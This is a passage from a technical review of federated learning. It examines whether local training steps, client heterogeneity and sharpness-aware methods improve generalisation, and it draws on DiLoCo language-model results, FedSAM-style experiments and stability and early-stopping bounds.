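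*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. Adding a preference for flat minima sped up this improvement where it would have happened anyway, but did not produce it alone. The paper also constructs solutions that memorise the training data and solutions that generalise, both with the same Hessian trace. A low trace is therefore not enough for good accuracy, and the evidence that local steps improve accuracy has to come from the experiments.

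### How the short-run and long-run effects fit together

The extra SDE drift is a different effect from the dispersion term, which made FedAvg worse in Lim and colleagues' experiments. The dispersion term requires heterogeneity and can occur without batch noise, whereas the extra drift depends on batch noise and can occur even when clients' data are homogeneous.

The dispersion term also moves the model faster than the noise does. It shifts the model by about (η²K²/4)∇V per round, which adds up to about (ηK/4)∇V over 1/η steps, or 1/(ηK) rounds. If ηK is held fixed, as in Gu and colleagues' theorem, this total does not shrink with η. The noise moves the model along the valley by only about η in the same period, and needs 1/η times as long to move it by an amount that does not depend on η. An expansion over a single round therefore includes the dispersion term but misses the SDE drift.

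Once training reaches a model that minimises every client's loss, the dispersion term has no effect. Noise can still move the model along the manifold if individual batches have non-zero gradients. If the clients have no common minimum, the dispersion term persists. Gu and colleagues' theorem does not apply in that case, because it requires every client to draw from the same training distribution.

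### Language models trained with many local steps

Developers of large language models now use local steps to train across several data centres. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each client trains on its own portion of the text for K steps with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update. The server then treats the average of the clients' changes to the model as a gradient and applies momentum to it.

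In principle, noise could favour flat minima here too. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a slow SDE for Adam, the basis of AdamW, and finds that Adam also lowers a measure of sharpness in the long run. If local steps regularised language models, DiLoCo should have a smaller gap between training and held-out loss, and more clients should help.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary parallel training, in which clients average their gradients at every step. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters on web text, using K = 30 for DiLoCo and the same amount of text for both methods. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

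| Parameters | Parallel training | DiLoCo, N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not run |

DiLoCo with one client had a lower held-out loss than parallel training at every model size, and with two clients it did so for models with at least 2.4 billion parameters. The extra drift in the slow SDE is proportional to N − 1, so it is zero for a single client and can't explain the gain there. Charles and colleagues credit that gain to the server's momentum, which acts only once every K steps. The loss rose with the number of clients, the opposite of what the slow SDE would suggest. It also rose with K, except that K = 1 was the worst setting. Adding clients and lengthening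 rounds raised the loss less in larger models.

Charles and colleagues also found no benefit from local steps when they trained for longer, on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, as the differences between the methods stayed about the same. They did not retune the learning rate or batch size for these runs, so they may have missed the conditions in which local steps help.

A lower held-out loss can come from better optimisation or from less overfitting, so experiments that also report training loss give more direct evidence. In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 215-million-parameter model on web text for 50,000 steps, using eight clients. AutoLoCo is a version of DiLoCo that adjusts the length of the rounds during training. They also adapted the quadratic synchronisation rule to language models.

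| Method | Number of averages | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel training | 50,000 | 2.7227 | 2.7233 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.8004 | 2.8020 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.7843 | 2.7842 |
| Quadratic rule | 41 | 2.8914 | 2.8793 |

For parallel training, the held-out loss exceeded the training loss by only 0.0006, so there was almost no overfitting for local steps to reduce. Every method with local steps had higher training and held-out losses than parallel training. The quadratic rule, which was derived from the theory of sharpness reduction, did worst. Its held-out loss was 0.012 below its training loss, but He and colleagues measured the training loss on the clients during the last 1,000 steps and the held-out loss on the final averaged model. The difference may therefore reflect the benefit of averaging rather than a smaller generalisation gap.

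The gap is missing because language models usually see most of their training text only once. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) describes pre-training as minimising the expected loss on fresh text from a fixed source. The training loss on a new batch then estimates the same quantity as the held-out loss, so any method that optimises faster will do better on both. Training also ends long before the loss reaches a minimum, and the model therefore never enters the phase that the slow SDE describes.

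Benchmark scores agree with the losses. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports training a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (word fragments), using eight clients that did not wait for one another. Without simulated hardware failures, the model averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for parallel training. The two methods also matched at 2 and 9 billion parameters. This is an engineering success because the clients exchanged far less data, but it gives no sign of regularisation.

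Local steps are more likely to improve generalisation in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are small enough to overfit. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 200,000 conversations with eight clients. The test loss was 0.8745 with parallel training, 0.8766 with AutoLoCo and 0.9112 with DiLoCo. However, they made only one pass over the data, and parallel training's test loss was within 0.001 of its training loss, so there was little overfitting for local steps to reduce. A fairer test of the slow SDE in language models would make many passes over a small dataset with a small learning rate, and report training and test loss for several values of K, the number of local steps.

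## Do differing client data lead to flatter or sharper models?

Batch noise moves local SGD towards flatter minima when clients share one dataset. For clients with different data, some researchers found that this heterogeneity sharpens the trained model, while others found that sharpness falls as heterogeneity rises. Much of this apparent conflict arises because they measured different models on different losses.

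### Local sharpness, global sharpness and the trace

Local sharpness is measured on each client's model with that client's data, and global sharpness is measured on the averaged model with all the data. Because both the model and the loss differ, a gap between the two does not prove that averaging harmed the model.

The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, can respond to heterogeneity differently from sharpness. At any given model, the global Hessian is the mean of the clients' Hessians, so the global trace is the mean of the clients' traces, but global sharpness can be lower than the clients' mean sharpness. Suppose one client's loss has curvature 4 in the first of two parameters and 0 in the second, and the other client's loss has the reverse. Each client has sharpness 4 and trace 4. The global loss has curvature 2 in both directions, so its trace is still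 4 but its sharpness is 2. Heterogeneous clients may well have different steep directions, and this alone would lower global sharpness below the clients' mean.

### Flat client models with a sharp average

Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*, measured both local and global sharpness. They split CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, over 100 clients and trained a small convolutional network for 20,000 rounds. With α = 0, where each client held a single class, local sharpness never exceeded 14, but the global sharpness of the averaged model was 93. Caldarola and colleagues attribute the flat local models to the fact that each client only had to recognise one class, which is easy.

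Flat client models can have a sharp average when the clients' data differ. A flat client model sits on a broad valley floor in that client's loss landscape. If the clients have similar data, their valley floors overlap, and the average of their models is probably on the shared part. If the data differ, the floors lie in different places, and the average falls between them, on the slopes of several valleys. *Consistency of Local and Global Flatness for Federated Learning* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for why local flatness does not guarantee a flat average.

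For example, two clients could have the one-parameter losses (x − 1)⁴ and (x + 1)⁴, each with zero curvature at its own minimum. The two minima average to x = 0, where the global loss is 1 and its curvature is 12. Averaging does not cause this sharpness, because the global curvature is 12 + 12x², which is at least 12 for every model. In other landscapes, the ground between the valleys could be a high plateau, with a large loss but little curvature. If clients settle in separate valleys, their average should therefore have a high global loss, but it will not always be sharp.

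### Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to the clients

Caldarola and colleagues tried to flatten the averaged model by training the clients with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), as FedSAM does. SAM computes each gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current weights, which approximately minimises the highest loss within that distance and so favours flat regions.

Caldarola and colleagues also tested FedASAM, a variant that adapts the neighbourhood to the scale of the parameters. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages global models from the last quarter of training on the server. The table gives results with five clients per round. The fifth-largest eigenvalues are calculated from the ratios they report.

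| Method | Global sharpness, α = 0 | Fifth eigenvalue, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Global sharpness, α = 1,000 | Fifth eigenvalue, α = 1,000 | Accuracy, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93 | 47 | 30.3% | 106 | 81 | 49.9% |
| FedSAM | 70 | 39 | 31.0% | 51 | 35 | 54.0% |
| FedASAM | 30 | 17 | 36.0% | 20 | 16 | 54.8% |
| FedAvg + SWA | 97 | 65 | 39.3% | 120 | 86 | 51.0% |

FedASAM reduced sharpness and improved accuracy on both splits. But at α = 0, FedSAM cut global sharpness by a quarter and raised accuracy by less than a point, while SWA raised accuracy by nine points and left the model slightly sharper. Caldarola and colleagues defend SWA because it lowered the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth, which they read as a sign of lower curvature overall, but the ratio fell because the fifth eigenvalue rose.

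SWA's gain probably comes instead from averaging over many rounds, which smooths out swings in the global model's accuracy on each class. At α = 0 with five clients, each round covers only five classes, so the model does well on those and loses accuracy on the others. With 20 clients per round, SWA added only 1.3 points, and in centralised training 0.5. Caldarola and colleagues also found that FedAvg needed about ten times as many rounds to converge at α = 0, so the accuracies there partly reflect slow optimisation.

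SCAFFOLD matched FedAvg on homogeneous data but failed at α = 0. Its accuracy was 32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65% for FedAvg, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which is chance level. When its clients also used the adaptive version of SAM, SCAFFOLD reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10 and 43.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 36.0% for FedASAM.

### The gap between local and global flatness

Lee and Yoon (2024), in *Rethinking the Flat Minima Searching in Federated Learning*, asked whether flat client models make the averaged model flat. They measured a model's sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of it. The flatness discrepancy is the averaged model's sharpness on the global loss minus the mean sharpness of the clients' models on their own losses. On CIFAR-100 with FedSAM, the discrepancy grew from 0.04 on nearly homogeneous data (α = 10) to 0.15 at α = 0.005 and 0.33 at α = 0,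 where a smaller α means that clients' data differ more. Test accuracy fell from 54.1% to 42.3% and 29.4% across the same settings.

A short calculation shows what drives the discrepancy. For small ρ, the largest rise is about ρ times the length of the gradient. The discrepancy is then at most about

ρ × mean of ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖ + ρL × mean of ‖y_i − x‖

where x is the averaged model, y_i is client i's model and L bounds the curvature. The first part depends on gradient dissimilarity and the second on client drift, and Lee and Yoon prove a bound of this form.

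To this order, however, flatness discrepancy depends on slopes, not curvature. In the two-client example with losses x²/2 and 4(x − 1)²/2, η = 0.1 and K = 10, FedAvg settles at 0.604, and the local models end each round at 0.211 and 0.998. The global curvature is 2.5, the mean of the clients' curvatures. Yet with ρ = 0.1 the flatness discrepancy is 0.038, because the clients finish near the bottom of their own losses while the average is on a slope of the global loss. A large discrepancy can therefore mean that training missed the global minimum, not necessarily that it found a sharp one.

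Lee and Yoon's method, FedGF, changes where clients compute their gradients. Each client estimates the uphill direction on the global loss from the difference between the last two server models, and finds the point a distance ρ from the server model in that direction. It then takes a weighted average of this global point and its usual SAM point, and computes the gradient there. The weight c on the global point rises towards 1 when the clients' models move far from the server's, as they do on heterogeneous data.

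With five clients per round and α = 0, FedGF reached 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63.6% and 29.4% for FedAvg. SCAFFOLD failed to train in this setting. At α = 0.005 on CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD reached 57.1%, well below FedAvg's 67.9%, but on nearly homogeneous CIFAR-100 data it reached 52.3%, compared with FedAvg's 50.4%.

FedGF's gain may have little to do with flatness. At c = 1, a client computes every gradient of the round at the same perturbed server model, however far its own model has moved. The method then amounts to mini-batch SGD with a SAM-style perturbation, and client drift no longer affects the gradients. When Lee and Yoon fixed c at 1 throughout training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at α = 0 was 44.4%, almost as high as with the full method. On nearly homogeneous data, c = 1 reduced accuracy from 54.1% to 46.7%. We would expect these results if local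 steps are harmful under extreme heterogeneity and useful otherwise.

### Later methods and where their gains come from

Liu, Shang and colleagues define flatness distance as the mean squared distance between the clients' models and their average. Despite its name, it measures drift, not curvature. In their method, FedNSAM, each client shifts its model along the momentum from past server updates before computing a gradient, as in Nesterov's accelerated method. Each client also uses this momentum as the direction of its SAM perturbation, so all clients perturb their models in the same direction.

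Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data*, propose FedSWA, in which each client's learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value during a round. The server then moves its model towards the average of the clients' models. In the experiments it moves 1.5 times the distance to the average, and so past it, although the method is named after weight averaging. A second version, FedMoSWA, adds control variates like SCAFFOLD's but makes the server's variate a running average that favours recent clients.

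The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The runs at α = 0 trained a small network for 20,000 rounds with five of 100 clients per round. The runs at α = 0.1 trained ResNet-18, a larger residual network, for 1,000 rounds with ten of 100 clients per round.

| Study | α | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FedSAM | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldarola and colleagues | 0 | 30.3 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 (FedASAM + SWA) |
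| Lee and Yoon | 0 | 29.4 | did not train | 29.4 | 45.4 (FedGF) |
| Liu, Shang and colleagues | 0.1 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 58.5 (FedNSAM) |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 0.1 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 50.3 (FedSWA), 61.9 (FedMoSWA) |

The last two studies share a lead author and nearly the same set-up, yet their results for SCAFFOLD differ by almost five points, so small differences between methods in this literature are weak evidence that one method is better. FedSAM's effect also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.6, Liu, Shang and colleagues found that it beat FedAvg by seven points with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but trailed it by more than six with ResNet-18.

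Both groups also tested parts of their methods separately, and most of the gain came from parts that do not search for flat minima. At α = 0.1, FedAvg with Nesterov momentum and no SAM reached 54.2% accuracy, achieving about two-thirds of FedNSAM's gain over FedAvg. At α = 0.6, FedMoSWA's control variates alone raised accuracy from 54.2% to 65.9%, compared with 59.8% for FedSWA alone and 67.9% for the two together.

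Several other methods use information about the global loss to choose the SAM perturbation. *Locally Estimated Global Perturbations are Better than Local Perturbations* (2024) introduced FedLESAM, in which each client estimates the perturbation from the change in the global model since that client last took part. In Liu, Shang and colleagues' tests, FedLESAM beat FedAvg by three points at α = 0.1 but lost to it by two at α = 0.6. *Beyond Local Sharpness* (2025), a follow-up by Caldarola's group, moves SAM to the server. The resulting client models lay in flat regions of both their own losses and the global loss.

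*FedScar* (ICML 2026) has each client record how the curvature of its loss persistently differs from that of the global loss, and use that difference to correct its local steps. It reduced flatness discrepancy and improved accuracy under severe heterogeneity, without extra communication. But it also pulls the clients' parameters together, so the improvement could come from lower drift as well as from flatter models.

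The clearest evidence that flatness adds something to agreement between clients comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Update Coordination and Flatness in Federated Learning*. They point out that when client i takes a step of size η, client j's loss changes by approximately

−η g_j·g_i + (η²/2) g_i·H_j g_i

Better agreement between the gradients makes the first term more negative, while flatter losses make the second term smaller. He, Huang and colleagues paired five ways of reconciling client updates with four flatness methods on four image datasets. Adding a flatness method generally raised both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-performing client. Each client kept a private classifier in these tests, so the results apply to shared features, not to a fully shared model.

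### Why the measurements disagree

For plain FedAvg, both direct comparisons found slightly lower global sharpness on heterogeneous data (α = 0). Caldarola and colleagues measured 93 at α = 0 and 106 at α = 1,000, and Lee and Yoon measured 82 at α = 0 and 103 at α = 10. The fifth eigenvalue fell much more, from 81 to 47, so the change was not limited to the steepest direction.

When clients train with SAM, the relationship reverses, and more heterogeneous data give a sharper global model. FedSAM's global sharpness was 37% higher at α = 0 than on homogeneous data in the first study and 71% higher in the second. Liu, Shang and colleagues likewise saw it rise as α fell from 0.6 to 0.1. These comparisons show that SAM flattens the averaged model less when clients' losses differ from the global one, but not that heterogeneity makes ordinary FedAvg sharper.

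Like its global sharpness, FedAvg's local sharpness falls as client data become more heterogeneous. In Khandelwal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the level at which it settled fell from about 550 to 350 as the split became more heterogeneous.

Lim and colleagues' argument that the dispersion term leads to sharper minima is about the trace, which none of these comparisons across heterogeneity levels includes. Two averaged models with the same largest eigenvalue could have very different traces, so the measurements above neither confirm nor refute the argument.

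### Does flatness predict accuracy?

Lee and Yoon measured six methods on both heterogeneous and nearly homogeneous CIFAR-100, which allows a direct comparison. The table also includes a smoothed loss, which is the average loss after small random shifts of the model. MoFedSAM adds the last server update to each local SAM step, and FedSMOO corrects each client's perturbation towards a shared one.

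| Method | Global sharpness, α = 0 | Smoothed loss, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Global sharpness, α = 10 | Accuracy, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.6 | 2.67 | 29.4% | 103.2 | 50.4% |
| MoFedSAM | 15.1 | 2.64 | 29.0% | 27.3 | 52.1% |
| FedSAM | 43.3 | 2.67 | 29.4% | 25.4 | 54.1% |
| FedGF | 14.1 | 1.36 | 45.4% | 23.5 | 54.2% |
| FedSMOO | 25.8 | 2.37 | 35.4% | 23.4 | 54.3% |
| FedASAM | 25.5 | 2.35 | 34.4% | 15.0 | 54.6% |

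On nearly homogeneous data, ranking the six methods from flattest to sharpest global model also ranked them from most to least accurate, although the top four were within 0.6 points of one another in accuracy. This relationship did not hold at α = 0, where MoFedSAM produced the second-flattest model but the least accurate, and FedSAM halved FedAvg's sharpness without any real gain in accuracy. FedAvg's model was also flatter at α = 0 than on nearly homogeneous data, but 21 points less accurate.

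The smoothed loss tracks accuracy better at α = 0, but it depends on the height of the loss as well as its flatness. In Lee and Yoon's maps of FedSAM's loss surface at α = 0, the lowest contour around a client's model is 0.0008 on that client's own loss. Around the averaged model, the lowest contour is 2.7 and the loss rises only to 3.1 over the mapped area. The averaged model therefore seems to lie on a high plateau, and its main problem is that it fits the data badly.

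Studies that change the training loss directly also report conflicting results. *Minimizing Layerwise Activation Norm Improves Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) penalises large activations inside the network, which lowered both the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the global model's Hessian. In *Federated Learning for Feature Generalization with Convex Constraints* (2026), constraints meant to improve generalisation raised the largest eigenvalue, and the paper presents this as evidence against using that eigenvalue to judge federated models. Sharpness is most useful for comparing models that fit the training data about equally well, but heterogeneity often prevents FedAvg from reaching a comparable fit in the rounds available.

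## Does communicating less often reduce overfitting?

The generalisation gap measures overfitting directly, whereas sharpness is at best an indirect sign of it. Several groups have bounded this gap for federated learning, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some find that the gap grows when clients communicate more often, others that it grows when clients take more local steps between communications. Much of the conflict arises because the groups hold different things fixed. Communicating less often means longer rounds if the total number of local steps is fixed, but less training if the length of a round is fixed.

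### Stability and the gap

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the model it produces. Suppose we train one model on a dataset, replace one example with a fresh example z from the same source, and train a second model. The loss on z is a test loss for the first model, which was not trained on z, and a training loss for the second, which was. Averaged over random datasets and over the choice of example to replace, the difference between these losses is exactly the generalisation gap. If the algorithm is stable, the two models are nearly the same, so the gap must be small.

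For example, the mean of n numbers minimises the average of (x − z)²/2 over them. Replacing one number moves the mean by 1/n of the change, and if the numbers have variance s², the expected gap between test and training loss is s²/n.

Test loss depends on both the gap and the optimisation error, which Sun and Tao call suboptimality. Longer training usually reduces the optimisation error, but it also widens the gap by giving individual examples more influence on the model. Test loss is lowest when these two changes balance.

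### Longer rounds with the same total training

Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, kept the amount of data and the number of local steps fixed and varied the number of rounds R. Each of N clients divides its n examples into R equal parts and uses one part per round, so more rounds mean shorter ones. For a loss between 0 and C, the expected gap is at most

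√( (C²/(2nN)) × Σ_i Σ_r I(i, r) )

where I(i, r) is the mutual information between the examples that client i uses in round r and the model it returns, given the server model it started from. Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, so a client that memorises its examples adds a lot to the sum. Some clients can overfit in some rounds without harm if the others keep the total low.

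To find how the gap depends on R, Sefidgaran and colleagues applied their method to support vector machines, linear classifiers that try to keep examples at least a margin θ away from the boundary between two classes. They defined the gap as the share of new examples that the model misclassifies minus the share of training examples that fall short of the margin. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

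(B/(Nθ)) × √( (1/n) Σ_r q^(2(R−r)) )

where B bounds the size of the inputs and q is the factor by which a round of local training shrinks the distance between two different starting models. The sum is 1 for a single round and R when q = 1. Each extra round adds a term, and shorter rounds bring q closer to 1, so the bound grows with R. The proof also requires a large number of clients.

An upper bound on the generalisation gap can grow with the number of communication rounds, R, even if the gap does not, so experiments are needed to check whether the gap grows too. It did in a test on telling the digits 1 and 6 apart, with 100 examples per client and 10, 20 or 50 clients. After five rounds, training error kept falling, while test error barely improved but did not get worse.

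The result for a neural network is stronger. Sefidgaran and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients for 150 epochs. Training loss fell as the number of rounds, R, increased, but test loss was lowest at about 100 rounds and then rose, as we would expect if infrequent averaging regularises the model. The clients shared one data distribution, so drift between clients with different data can't explain this, but the noise effect that Gu and colleagues described could. The clients also reused their data over many epochs, which the bound for support vector machines does not cover.

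### How differences between clients affect the gap

Sun, Niu and Wei (2023), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, derived stability bounds that include heterogeneity. They measure it by the total variation distance D_i between client i's data distribution and the average distribution, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For FedAvg with convex losses and equally large clients, the gap is at most

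(2M/(nN)) × Σ_r ηK(1 + LηK)(2MD + ‖∇F(x_r)‖ + σ)

where D is the largest D_i, F is the expected loss on new data, x_r is the server model in round r and σ is the size of the batch noise. M bounds how fast the loss changes with the model, and L bounds how fast the gradient does. The gap shrinks with more data, and grows with heterogeneity, with batch noise and with the distance ηK that clients can travel in a round. It also depends on convergence, because the gradients ‖∇F(x_r)‖ become small sooner if the method converges faster.

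The bounds don't show whether SCAFFOLD overfits more or less than FedAvg. For convex losses, the heterogeneity term grows like R for FedAvg and only like R^(1/12) log R for SCAFFOLD, but Sun and colleagues let SCAFFOLD's learning rate shrink during training and kept FedAvg's constant. For non-convex losses, where both learning rates shrink, the term grows more slowly for FedAvg (R^(1/24) log R) than for SCAFFOLD (R^(1/8) log R). Sun and colleagues warn against ranking the algorithms by these bounds.

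In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, ten clients trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. The clients' data ranged from identical mixes of digits to only two digits per client. The researchers compared models at equal training loss, and the gap grew with heterogeneity for FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and FedProx.

Sefidgaran and colleagues found the opposite when they added random noise to the images of a fifth of the clients. The gap was smaller than with identical clients, but the training error was higher. They compared models after the same number of rounds, so the noisy clients' model had fitted its training data less closely, and its smaller gap is no evidence that it is better. Comparing at equal training loss avoids this problem, and on that comparison heterogeneity made overfitting worse.

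### More local steps with the same number of rounds

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning*, analyse the gap and the optimisation error together. If x and x′ are the models that result from two datasets differing in one example, the sum of the gap and the optimisation error is at most

((L + γ)/2) × E‖x − x′‖² + (1/(2γ) + C) × E‖∇f(x)‖²

where γ is any positive number and the constant C converts a squared gradient into an optimisation error. The stability term, E‖x − x′‖², grows in proportion to K and as a power of the number of rounds. The gradient term falls during training, and if G² bounds the gradient dissimilarity and Δ is the initial excess loss, it is at most of order

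√( Δ(σ²/K + G²)/R ) + (σ² + KG²)/R

Zeng and colleagues conclude that, if the learning rate shrinks like 1/K, more local steps widen the gap but speed up convergence by more, so the best test loss during training improves. The formula supports this for batch noise, which extra steps average away, but not for heterogeneity, because G² is not divided by K in the first term and is multiplied by K in the second.

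One test of the trade-off used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a Dirichlet split of α = 0.1, and ten clients per round. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and 500 rounds, K = 1 and K = 3 were still underfitting at the end, and K = 5 had just reached its lowest test loss. K = 10 began to overfit after about 100 rounds, and K = 20 did so even earlier. Reducing the server's learning rate during training prevented the early overfitting at K = 10.

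The gap seems to have depended on the total amount of training. It reached 0.2 after about 150 rounds with K = 20 and about 300 rounds with K = 10, which is 3,000 consecutive local steps in both cases. Overfitting appeared in fewer rounds with the larger K, but on this evidence longer rounds neither reduced nor increased it for the same amount of training.

### Early stopping and the ridge penalty

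A popular argument that limited local training regularises the model compares it with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a weight-decay penalty (w/2)‖x‖². In a direction of curvature a, K steps of gradient descent cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηa)^K of the distance to the minimum, while minimising the loss plus a ridge penalty covers a/(a + w). These fractions are close if w = 1/(ηK). For η = 0.1 and K = 10, they are 0.096 and 0.091 at curvature 0.1, and 0.99 and 0.80 at curvature 4. Stopping early therefore limits progress towards the minimum most in the flat directions, where the data constrain the solution least and noise distorts it most.

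A federated client, however, starts each round from the server's model, so this penalty pulls it towards that model rather than towards zero. The pull on the final model weakens as the server's model moves. If all clients have the same curvature, R rounds cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηa)^(KR) of the distance from the initial model to the minimum, which corresponds to a penalty of 1/(ηKR) towards the initial model. Then only the total number of steps matters, so ten steps in each of two rounds have the same effect as 20 steps in one.

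Early stopping also helps only if the model would otherwise overfit. Suppose the model starts at a distance of 1 from the true value, all clients have curvature 1 and η = 0.1. Noise shifts the minimum of the training loss away from the true value by a random amount with variance v. The table gives the model's expected squared error.

| Total local steps KR | Noisy data, v = 0.25 | Clean data, v = 0.01 |
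|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.022 |
| no limit | 0.250 | 0.010 |

Stopping after 20 steps reduces the error by 17% compared with training to the end when the data is noisy, but more than doubles it when the data is clean. Adding clients makes early stopping less useful, because averaging over their data reduces v.

Su, Xu and Yang (2021), in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx*, prove a more general version for kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a possibly infinite set of features. After R rounds, the squared prediction error is at most 3κ times the sum of

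- a bias of at most D₀²/(2eηKR), where D₀ is the initial distance from the true function and e ≈ 2.718
- a variance of at most (σ²/(nN)) × Σ_j min(1, ηKRλ_j), where σ² is the variance of the label noise and the λ_j are the eigenvalues of the data's kernel matrix
- a term for differences between the clients' true functions.

As ηKR grows, the bias falls and the variance rises. Su and colleagues therefore stop training at about the last round in which the bound on the bias exceeds the bound on the variance. With more local steps, training reaches that point in fewer rounds, but the factor κ also rises. This factor is γK/(1 − (1 − γ)^K), where γ is η times the largest client curvature. For γ = 0.1, κ is 1.5 at K = 10 and 10 at K = 100. In this theory, local steps reduce communication but lose some accuracy, and the regularisation comes from stopping early.

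### Accurate models that do not minimise the training loss

Su and colleagues also explain why FedAvg can predict well although it settles at the minimum of a surrogate loss instead of the global training loss. The minimum of the global training loss is only an estimate of the true model, since it depends on noisy labels. FedAvg's fixed point is a different estimate from the same data, and it need not be much worse.

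If a model has d parameters, all clients share one true model, and the pooled data determine every parameter well, FedAvg's squared error provably falls exponentially fast to order κσ²d/(nN). No method trained centrally on all the data can do better than σ²d/(nN), up to a constant. Early stopping is unnecessary because the number of parameters limits the variance.

One test used 25 clients, 100 parameters and 500 examples per client. With K = 5 and K = 10 local steps per round, the norm of the training loss gradient stayed well above zero however long training ran. But the error in the parameters was almost the same as with K = 1, and FedAvg reached it in about 1/K as many rounds. In another test, each of 20 clients saw a different short interval of a curve. The prediction error was close to the best possible, though slightly higher with K = 10. In these tests, missing the minimum of the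 training loss did almost no harm, but it didn't improve the estimates.

The ridge analogy suggests one case where missing that minimum could help. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) describes local steps as a filter that reduces the influence of directions in which one client's loss curves sharply, and suggests this could improve generalisation when a few unusual clients distort the global loss. Its simulation of the fixed point, with one client whose loss curves very sharply, illustrates the filter but does not measure test error.

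The filter would help when label noise causes some of the differences between clients' optima. Suppose this noise shifts client i's optimum from a common true value with variance s²/a_i, where a_i is the client's curvature, and real differences between clients add a variance of τ². The most accurate weighted average of the optima then weights client i in proportion to a_i/(a_i + s²/τ²). Under the ridge approximation, FedAvg uses these weights when ηK = τ²/s².

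For two clients with curvatures 1 and 4, and s² = τ² = 1, the minimum of the global loss has a variance of 0.880 around the common value. FedAvg with η = 0.1 and K = 10 has a variance of 0.770, close to the lowest possible value of 0.769. Drift helps here because the steeper client is less informative about the common value than its curvature implies. In the earlier least-squares example, where the clients did not really differ (τ² = 0), the global minimum was more accurate. The gain also applies only to the common value, which matters for clients that did not take part in training. For new data from the same two clients, the global minimum is still better on average.

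### When heterogeneous training underfits

Regularisation is harmful if the model hasn't yet fitted the patterns in the training data. In *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured training loss and test accuracy for four networks at different levels of heterogeneity. The tasks were classifying newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), classifying images (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and understanding language (GLUE).

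| Network and task | Training loss, α = 0.001 | Test accuracy, α = 0.001 | Training loss, α = 0.1 | Test accuracy, α = 0.1 | Training loss, α = 10 | Test accuracy, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 20 Newsgroups | 0.79 | 44.2% | 0.04 | 74.7% | 0.03 | 74.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.18 | 47.9% | 0.50 | 54.2% | 0.21 | 57.0% |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.59 | 77.7% | 0.33 | 80.3% | 0.33 | 80.7% |
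| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters), GLUE | 1.62 | 60.5% | 0.79 | 78.1% | 0.42 | 82.9% |

In every row, the most heterogeneous split has the highest training loss and the lowest accuracy, which is underfitting. A useful regulariser would have raised both training loss and accuracy. Lei and colleagues suggest that heterogeneity can also sometimes prevent overfitting, but these results contain no clear example of it.

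They attribute the underfitting to the distance between the clients' optima, which they say sets a lower bound on the global loss. For two clients with losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, for example, no model can bring the mean loss below 0.5. But central training on the same data would face the same bound, because dividing a fixed dataset among clients differently doesn't change the global loss, as long as each client's weight is proportional to its number of examples. The bound therefore can't explain why the same network fits the same images worse at α = 0.001 than at α = 10. The more likely cause is that FedAvg fails to reach the lowest loss available, because of drift or too few rounds.

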